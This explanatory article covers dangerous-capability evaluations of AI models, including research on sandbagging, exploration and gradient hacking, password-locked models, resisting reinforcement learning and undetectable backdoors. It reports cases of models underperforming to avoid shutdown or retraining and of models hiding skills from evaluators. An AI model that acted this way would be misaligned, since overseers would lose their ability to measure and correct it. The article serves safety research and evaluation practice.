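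Another kind of test uses reinforcement learning. For example, to test the hypothetical model that can rent cloud computers and train other models on them, evaluators could let it try many times in an isolated environment, reward it when it succeeds, and see how good it becomes. The result is trustworthy only if the model isn't exploration hacking, which means avoiding the actions that would earn a reward so that training never reinforces them. If the model never succeeds at training another model, the evaluators have nothing to reward.

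In the third kind of test, the evaluators supply the right answers. They might collect multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, randomly split them into two sets, fine-tune the model on one set and test it on the other. Exploration hacking can't interfere with this, because the model doesn't produce its own training examples. The remaining danger is gradient hacking, in which a model thinks in a way that controls how training changes it. For example, a model might commit to failing completely if it ever notices that its goals have changed. Any small change to its goals would then make its answers worse, so training would tend not to change them.

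Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would be very hard, because the model would need to predict how changes to its own weights would affect its thinking. He expects fine-tuning tests to remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability, unless a developer does something like letting a model edit its own weights.

Evaluators might still need reinforcement learning, because they can often recognise a success that they couldn't have produced themselves. They can first fine-tune the model on mediocre human examples, so that it succeeds occasionally, and then use reinforcement learning to reward its best attempts.

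### More ordinary failures

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published in January 2025, argues that fine-tuning on examples could fail for much more ordinary reasons than gradient hacking. (Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies AI safety.)

Evaluators may have too few examples for fine-tuning, since experts have to write them and their time is expensive. A few examples could be enough, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. But if a model underperforms on only a small share of the training tasks, correcting this barely improves its overall results, so training may not remove the behavior.

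The training tasks may also differ from the test tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who picks five at random for training and tests on the rest. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI models, and that task ends up in the test half, the training may not affect the sandbagging. A random split makes the two halves similar only when there are many tasks.

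Even if the training and test tasks are identical, the model might detect whether it is continuing text a human wrote, as in training, or its own text, as in the test. It could then imitate the human in training and still underperform in the test. Evaluators could make the two harder to tell apart by having humans rewrite parts of the model's own answers at irregular points.

Human examples may also be worse than the model's own best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Training an agent to work like the experts could therefore make it worse at the tasks, and evaluators would underestimate the agent even if it wasn't hiding anything.

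These objections seem right, but they don't show how often fine-tuning fails. Redwood Research calls that a messy empirical question.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models with a known hidden skill. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill through fine-tuning, without the password. Because they could measure each model's performance with the password, they knew how much there was to recover.

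The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three tasks, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

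The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their performance with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on examples from an earlier version of Claude, so the results may have understated what Claude 3 could do.

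A model with hidden skills in several subjects usually recovered them all after training on just one of those subjects, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject where the model had no hidden skills did little to recover them. Evaluators therefore need some idea of where a model might be sandbagging.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there was little to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

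These locks were fairly easy to remove. Small models whose skills had been locked since the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals, to lock a skill more securely behind a password in the prompt. Combinations of prompting techniques still worked quite well on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction. The ability to write code was harder to recover, and only fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse succeeded against the circuit-broken model. On both tasks, altering the model's internal signals directly was less effective than fine-tuning.

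More precise changes to a model's internals may work better. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different parts of a text. They asked four open models the same 400 general knowledge questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. Heads that normally worked as a group became less closely connected when the models sandbagged. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random ones, and lowered scores by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly. However, finding these heads required comparing sandbagged answers with honest ones, which evaluators may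 not have if a model is already sandbagging.

### An auditing game

An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging doesn't know whether it has a hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied this problem with a game. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated a smaller Llama model. The other three were harmless, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the blue team.

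In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
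| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A harmless small model with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about only one model in the first phase, and it judged only Cedar fit to release. It was most suspicious of Yew, a disguised copy of the model it had received as a trustworthy example for comparison. The team probably overstated its confidence because the rules required high confidence to win, but it had clearly failed to tell the sandbaggers from the others.

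The team did slightly better in the second phase, judging two models correctly. It took a single transcript in which a Claude model solved one of the test problems, trained a model on it repeatedly, and measured the improvement. Cedar improved sharply across several tests. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but later analysis showed that the training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

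Other kinds of training were less useful. Training the models not to refuse brought their refusal rates close to zero but didn't recover the hidden skills, and their scores on most tasks fell. This differs from the result in *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies succeeded because their training examples were closer to the tests.

The game used one blue team and two sandbaggers built from the same base model, so it can't show how often evaluators would succeed in general. Still, fine-tuning on one correct example was enough to unlock every skill the two sandbaggers were hiding. Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, because fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too.

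### Resisting reinforcement learning

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that could resist reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on biology and programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover its skills.

Their method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and makes the better answers more likely. The model learns nothing from a question if all its answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model answers each question eight times and accidentally answers correctly 5% of the time. At least one of the eight answers will be right on about a third of the questions (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%), so training has something to reinforce. If the model accidentally answers correctly only 0.1% of the time, at least one answer will be right on fewer than 1% of the questions.

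The effect of reinforcement learning depended heavily on how a model underperformed. One version tried to choose a wrong answer to each multiple-choice question in WMDP-Bio. It followed this strategy 95% of the time, but reinforcement learning still raised its score from 25% to over 50%. Another version tried to choose the shortest answer. It followed this rule only 80% of the time, yet its score didn't rise at all. Jang and colleagues explain that a fixed rule tends to produce the same answer on every attempt, so the rewards rarely differ.

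A more realistic version could search for information with a simulated web tool. It underperformed only when the prompt contained a tag marking the question as an evaluation. For example, it might search for "biology studies" when asked about a particular virus, instead of searching for the virus's name. Reinforcement learning made this model better at answering questions without the tag and worse at answering questions with it. The original Qwen3-14B improved on both, so the training method was working.

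A third model wrote programs with subtle bugs when its input included the name of a software tool that evaluators often use. It passed about 65% of the test cases normally and 20% when the name was present. A strongly locked version resisted reinforcement learning, but a version that had received less of the locking training did not. Jang and colleagues found that training on programming tasks was harder to resist in general, because a program can pass some of its test cases and fail others. Even poor attempts therefore earn different rewards, which the training can use to improve the model's performance.

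Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly recovered the skills that reinforcement learning couldn't. The biology model's score on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98% within 10 training steps. Even the strongly locked programming model recovered after about 100 steps of training on good examples from a smaller model.

These results support Hubinger's distinction between exploration hacking and the harder problem of gradient hacking. They also help explain why reinforcement learning did better in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. A model that imitates a weaker model will sometimes succeed by accident, but one that deliberately follows a strategy for failing may almost never succeed.

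Jang and colleagues tested whether models would withhold capabilities without special training to do so. They told several leading models that they were in training and that showing a dangerous skill would lead to shutdown or retraining. Models that received only basic information about their training mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid spreading harmful knowledge. With more information and an explicit strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. These models could follow such a strategy but rarely adopted one without being given it. Both are now old, and newer models might behave differently.

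### Revealing a skill or teaching it

If a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. Telling a model to act as a professional translator could reveal that it knows French, but giving it a French dictionary would supply much of the knowledge. A large set of training examples can also supply much of the knowledge being tested.

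The most direct way to tell these apart is to give the same training to a model that is known to lack the skill, which serves as a control. Any improvement in the control must come from teaching, or from something minor such as learning the format of the test. The rest of the tested model's improvement is then an estimate of how much it was hiding:

hidden skill ≈ improvement in the tested model − improvement in the control

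For example, suppose fine-tuning raises the tested model's score from 30% to 70% and the control's from 30% to 38%. About 32 points of the tested model's 40-point gain would then come from hidden skill, and the other 8 from what it learned in training.

The auditing game shows why this control is necessary. The model that the blue team knew to be harmless improved by 10 percentage points on one set of reasoning tasks after training on a single example. Baobab, also harmless, improved by 10 points on a difficult science test. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the example. Even the sandbaggers' improvements weren't entirely due to hidden skill. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so something else must explain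 the remaining gain of roughly 22 points.

But a badly chosen control can give the wrong answer. A small model may lack the skill but also learn more slowly than a large one. The large model would then improve more even if it had no hidden skill, and the formula would count the difference as hidden skill. A better control would be a model of the same size, with the same general training, that had never learned the subject. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data are close to this ideal. Building one to match a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive.

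The content of the training examples provides more evidence. If training on a single example greatly improves a model's answers to many virology questions, it probably revealed knowledge the model already had, as training on harmless papers did for the unlearned models.

Evaluators can also make fine-tuning less likely to teach the tested skill by training on one task and testing on another, but this makes selective sandbagging easier to miss. When Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar on a science question, its score on the hacking exercises rose by 17 percentage points. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its score on them.

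If training doesn't raise a score, evaluators need a different control, namely a similar model that has the skill and isn't withholding it. Jang and colleagues used the original Qwen3-14B as this control. If that model hadn't improved either, the method might have been too weak.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so its developer needs to know what an attacker could teach it as well as what it can already do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

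The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero without making the model noticeably less capable. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser more effectively and practised on specialist questions, including laboratory instructions into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes. The hacking version practised on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

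On a test of long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored near zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned biology version beat the expert score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to removing refusals and partly to greater skill, but they don't give a full breakdown. The total improvement matters more than the breakdown for judging what an attacker could do.

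The hacking version did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, it failed every attempt to break into a simulated network. The model hadn't been refusing these tasks before fine-tuning, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but not when trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

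According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the High threshold. On most of the biology tests, other open models already did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

The low hacking scores of gpt-oss-120b probably reflect a real lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it mainly with reinforcement learning, so exploration hacking could in theory have made the results too low. Jang and colleagues based their web tool experiment on this work, and their locked model resisted training. But there is no particular sign that gpt-oss-120b was hiding anything. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned it on successful solutions to hacking exercises, which exploration hacking couldn't have prevented, and its scores rose by no more than four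 percentage points.

A real attacker might still do better. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that someone could try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Attackers can also use better methods discovered later, whereas OpenAI had to make its decision using the methods available in 2025.

### The five cases

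If a model shows a capability openly, evaluators don't need fine-tuning to find it. Fine-tuning can still show how much an attacker could strengthen it, which matters before a developer releases the weights.

Fine-tuning works very well on capabilities that a model refuses to use, because refusals take little effort to remove. It can't be the only step, though, because a model that has stopped refusing might still give poor answers on purpose, as Cedar and Oak did after training against refusals.

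Fine-tuning is also a good test for suppressed capabilities, which it usually recovers better than any prompt. Evaluators should compare the result with that of fine-tuning a model that never learned the subject. Otherwise, they may conclude that an attempt to remove the capability failed when the model had just learned it quickly from the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning on correct examples of a task is the best method tested so far for revealing withheld capabilities. It worked on nearly every model that researchers had built to underperform, often with very few examples. But those models followed fairly simple rules, and a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might adapt to the training. If nobody can supply good examples, evaluators have to rely on reinforcement learning instead, which a model can resist by never performing at its best.

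Fine-tuning can also bring out a capability that was merely under-elicited, so a higher score doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging or just needed practice. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely train models on the test tasks, since this removes both problems. But training on another model's examples can disrupt how a reasoning model normally works, so evaluators should keep the higher of the scores from before and after training.

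## What follows when the tests find nothing

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't show that a model is safe to release, even if a developer runs all of these tests and finds no dangerous capability. Their reason is that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Completing a simulated attack shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with help that nobody thought to give it.

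Redwood Research is more hopeful, and defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the harm a model could do in a particular deployment. The two positions are closer than they look, because this upper bound depends on several assumptions. For a clean result to show that a released model lacks a dangerous capability, four things have to be true:

1. The tests covered the ways the capability could appear.
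2. The testers' elicitation was at least as strong as anything the model will meet in use.
3. The model did not behave differently because it was being tested.
4. The model that the developer tested is the one it released.

If the four premises were independent and evaluators were 90% sure of each, they could be only 66% sure that all four were true (0.9⁴ = 0.656). If any premise were false, the clean result would no longer be a good reason to think the model safe, though the model might still be safe.

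### Coverage and elicitation

The premise about coverage is open to objection because nobody can list every way a capability could appear. Even a complete set of tests for single flaws would have missed CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined flaws.

Evaluators may not need to test every route if all the routes share a step that the model can't do. Redwood Research notes that a proxy task can consist of easier components of the dangerous task. Suppose every way of breaking into a certain network requires finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. If a model can't find flaws even in simple programs, evaluators can rule out all the routes at once. This works less well if someone else can supply the missing step. For example, a criminal might buy a flaw and want the model's help using it. Once the model can do the easier component, evaluators have to go back to listing routes.

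Whether elicitation was strong enough depends partly on who might misuse the model. Redwood Research suggests comparing the red team's labour and skill with those of the people it represents. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might use a model and is probably more skilled. But no red team can represent everyone who might work on a model over several years. Those people's methods will also improve, so a model with published weights could become much more dangerous without its developer doing anything.

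Evaluators can compensate by giving the red team advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They can also fine-tune the model, which usually recovers at least as much capability as prompts alone could. These measures make the premise plausible for a closed model over the next few months, but they are much less reassuring for an open model.

### Behaviour under test and after release

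A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that current evaluations can hardly rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. That argument concerns future systems that outperform top human experts, but a less capable model could also hide a skill.

Redwood Research lists three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it is unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as a model that was trying would. A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may also get scores that look odd, while one that sandbags on many is more likely to lose the behavior in ordinary training, because its developer is constantly trying to make it better at useful work.

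The first kind of evidence is weaker than it used to be. In January 2025, Redwood Research thought that models could barely reason about deception in this way, but OpenAI has since found that Astra can underperform undetected when told to. The other two kinds depend on knowing what score to expect. Evaluators can reasonably rely on that for programming, where they have years of results, but not for an unusual skill such as fooling a monitor that reads the model's internal signals. They therefore have good reason to fine-tune the model on correct answers as well when testing for the most dangerous capabilities.

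The premise that the developer tested the released model may not hold even if the weights are the same, because a product also includes tools, filters and settings. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from a configuration with special access for defensive security work, not the default one. This makes the test more cautious, because ordinary users get a more restricted product.

Changes after release can make a model more capable than its tests showed. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI says that dots build on existing capabilities, but an agent that runs all the time might manage tasks that the same model couldn't finish in a short test. Developers can address this by repeating the relevant tests before adding a major new tool, as they would for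 a new model.

### Zero failures in 3,000 prompts

Even if all four premises hold, a clean result can't show that a model never fails. Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 prompts at random from real use, and the model gives no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts would be:

chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 1 in 1,000 is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A convenient approximation for large samples is:

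highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table shows what this would mean for a model that receives ten million requests a day.

| Random prompts with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than the limit, or even zero. But to show that a model fails no more than once a day, evaluators would need to test 30 million prompts, or three days of traffic, and find no failures. They would also need a way to grade all the answers. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles.

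The same reasoning applies to tests of skill, which often have very small samples. A model that fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack could still have a success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Inputs unlike the sample

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Suppose one jailbreak always works on a model but appears in only 1 of every 10 million prompts. A random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it. If someone then publishes the jailbreak, and attackers send it automatically until it makes up 1 in 100 prompts, the failure rate will be ten times the limit, even though the limit was calculated correctly for the original mix of prompts.

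A failed search doesn't give even this limited kind of bound, because red-teamers don't choose their attempts at random. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that none of 198,000 red-teaming attempts produced a universal jailbreak. This doesn't show that the failure rate for users or future attackers is below 3 in 198,000, or 1 in 66,000. The next attacker might succeed immediately with an idea that none of the red-teamers had.

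The same problem affects gradient-based search, which explores only a small and carefully chosen part of the possible inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. No practical search could find an input that produces a particular hash, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate how often random inputs would produce that hash.

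### Forecasting from the worst queries

A sample with no failures can still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures that would appear only after many more queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful output. This probability may be small but above zero even for a query that the model almost always refuses. If evaluators can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, they can calculate its chance of writing one specific harmful answer without sampling thousands of answers.

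The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

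In this invented example, evaluators have 1,000 queries and find the first two values in the table. The method gives the other two.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one draws the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Evaluators who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

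Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance to check their forecasts. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they tested how well the method predicted the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses were probably much larger.

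Underestimates matter most, because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. It also predicted a propensity fairly well, namely how often instructions from app developers, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

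Many small risks can also add up. If 50,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰). A developer that looked only for individual prompts that work reliably would miss this risk.

However, the forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when attackers adapt, and they checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the original number of queries. A popular model may receive billions of queries a day. The experiments also used Claude models from 2024 and mostly measured the probability that a model would produce a known harmful text or keyword, so they are better evidence about how often refusals fail than about whether a model could guide someone through making a weapon.

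### Estimating from a model's internal signals

Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events in much simpler models. They tried to estimate how often random inputs would make each of three small language models, with one, two and four layers, produce a particular token. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The researchers found them by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs of each kind, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

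One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then adjusts for how rare those inputs are. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in 1 in a million prompts. If evaluators test 1,000 prompts that contain the word and the model misbehaves on 100 of them, the overall rate is 10% of 1 in a million, or 1 in 10 million. This works only if evaluators know how common the inputs are. If the search finds no misbehavior, the estimate is zero, even if the model misbehaves on inputs the search missed.

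The other approach doesn't need an example of the rare output. The best version records the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs and splits each signal into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the rare output. With 65,000 inputs, this gives more than 4 billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

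Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. But Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities before comparing the methods, and evaluators of a real model wouldn't have those probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticises this adjustment and uses a measure that doesn't need it. The paper found that search-based methods often estimate the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while the method based on splitting signals tends to overestimate it. The paper's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if the model's signals have a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of six stages leading to the rare output, the overall probability is 1 in a million.

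When overestimates and underestimates counted about the same, this method did better than the signal-splitting one on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it.

None of this work is close to ruling out a dangerous capability in a leading model. The targets were single tokens, which a developer could simply block, whereas a cyberattack involves a long series of actions that depend on how other computers respond. Wu and Hilton still think estimates from internal signals are worth pursuing, because they might work where searches fail.

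### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that models can have hidden behaviours that no practical test can find. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides who gets a loan. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing details such as the last digits of the amount requested.

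The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor like this to any model. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help someone without the key create new ones. A developer could block those inputs, as they might block an odd trigger word, but the backdoor would stay open because the key holder could make more.

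The researchers proved a stronger result for two simple types of model. The dishonest trainer can use the agreed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. Even someone with the finished model's weights and all the training data has no efficient way to tell that the model has a backdoor.

Evaluators therefore can't clear a model based on a clean result if they don't trust whoever trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it, but each has problems. The customer could ask the company to prove that it trained the model correctly and chose its random numbers fairly, but this takes much more computation. Further training may not help, because backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes them, but too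 much noise makes the model useless.

The proof requires someone to build the backdoor deliberately and keep the key, so it doesn't show that every model might contain something equally well hidden. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a check for a secret signature. The stronger result also applies only to models far simpler than a large language model. Someone who can only add bad examples to the training data may not be able to hide a backdoor this well, since Goldwasser and colleagues think that adding them would probably leave detectable traces.

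For a model that nobody has sabotaged, the proof shows only that good behaviour on every tested input doesn't guarantee good behaviour on all inputs. It gives no estimate of how often dangerous hidden behaviours arise by accident or how hard they are to find.

### Margins, retests and "cannot rule out"

Evaluators can leave a safety margin and count a model as safe only if it scores well below the level that would worry them. Suppose a developer decides that 60% on a virology test would be dangerous, and its new model scores 30%. If better elicitation has never raised a similar model's score by more than 20 points, the new model would probably stay below 60% even with better elicitation. But past gains may be a poor guide, since allowing several attempts raised Google DeepMind's result on AI research tasks by far more than 20 points.

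They can also repeat the tests. Redwood Research recommends testing a model under somewhat harsher conditions than it currently faces, then testing it again as tools and training methods improve. Retesting is of little use once the weights are public.

Finally, a developer can treat a capability as present when it can't rule it out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. The company therefore applied ASL-3, a stricter set of security and misuse protections, and said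 it might relax them if further tests showed they weren't needed.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

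OpenAI acted before its evidence was conclusive. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August.

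The company then looked for better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the test's material might have leaked into training. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a malicious file. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

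The precaution was justified in this case, and waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But under this standard, a developer could apply strict safeguards to a model that turns out not to need them, and those safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. If developers said "cannot rule out" about every model and every threshold, their tests would no longer help them make decisions. Anthropic avoided this with Opus 4 by ruling out the need for its next level of protection, ASL-4.

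### The argument from inability

Until recently, developers could usually defend a release by arguing that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Some evidence supported his prediction. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts who could use the internet.

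The table shows how the argument has fared since then.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Could not rule it out |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | High, for biology and hacking | Not reached, even after hostile fine-tuning |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4, for automating AI research | Not reached, but harder to rule out |
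| August 2026 | Astra | Critical, for hacking | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it |

Shlegeris's prediction proved right within months for one important threshold, but it was too broad if he meant that every such argument would fail within a year. OpenAI relied partly on gpt-oss-120b's limited abilities when it released the model's weights in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, was still below the Critical threshold for hacking.

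The argument has also become weaker where developers still make it. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, it said that ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that once models can do dangerous things, developers will have to argue that their precautions would stop the models from doing them. Evaluators would then test the precautions. For instance, they might assume that a model is trying to get past its monitors and have a red team devise strategies for it. Shlegeris compares this to a bank, which expects some tellers to be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. In early 2025, Chan thought developers were "not at all" ready to rely on such tests, which were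 still crude and lacked common standards.
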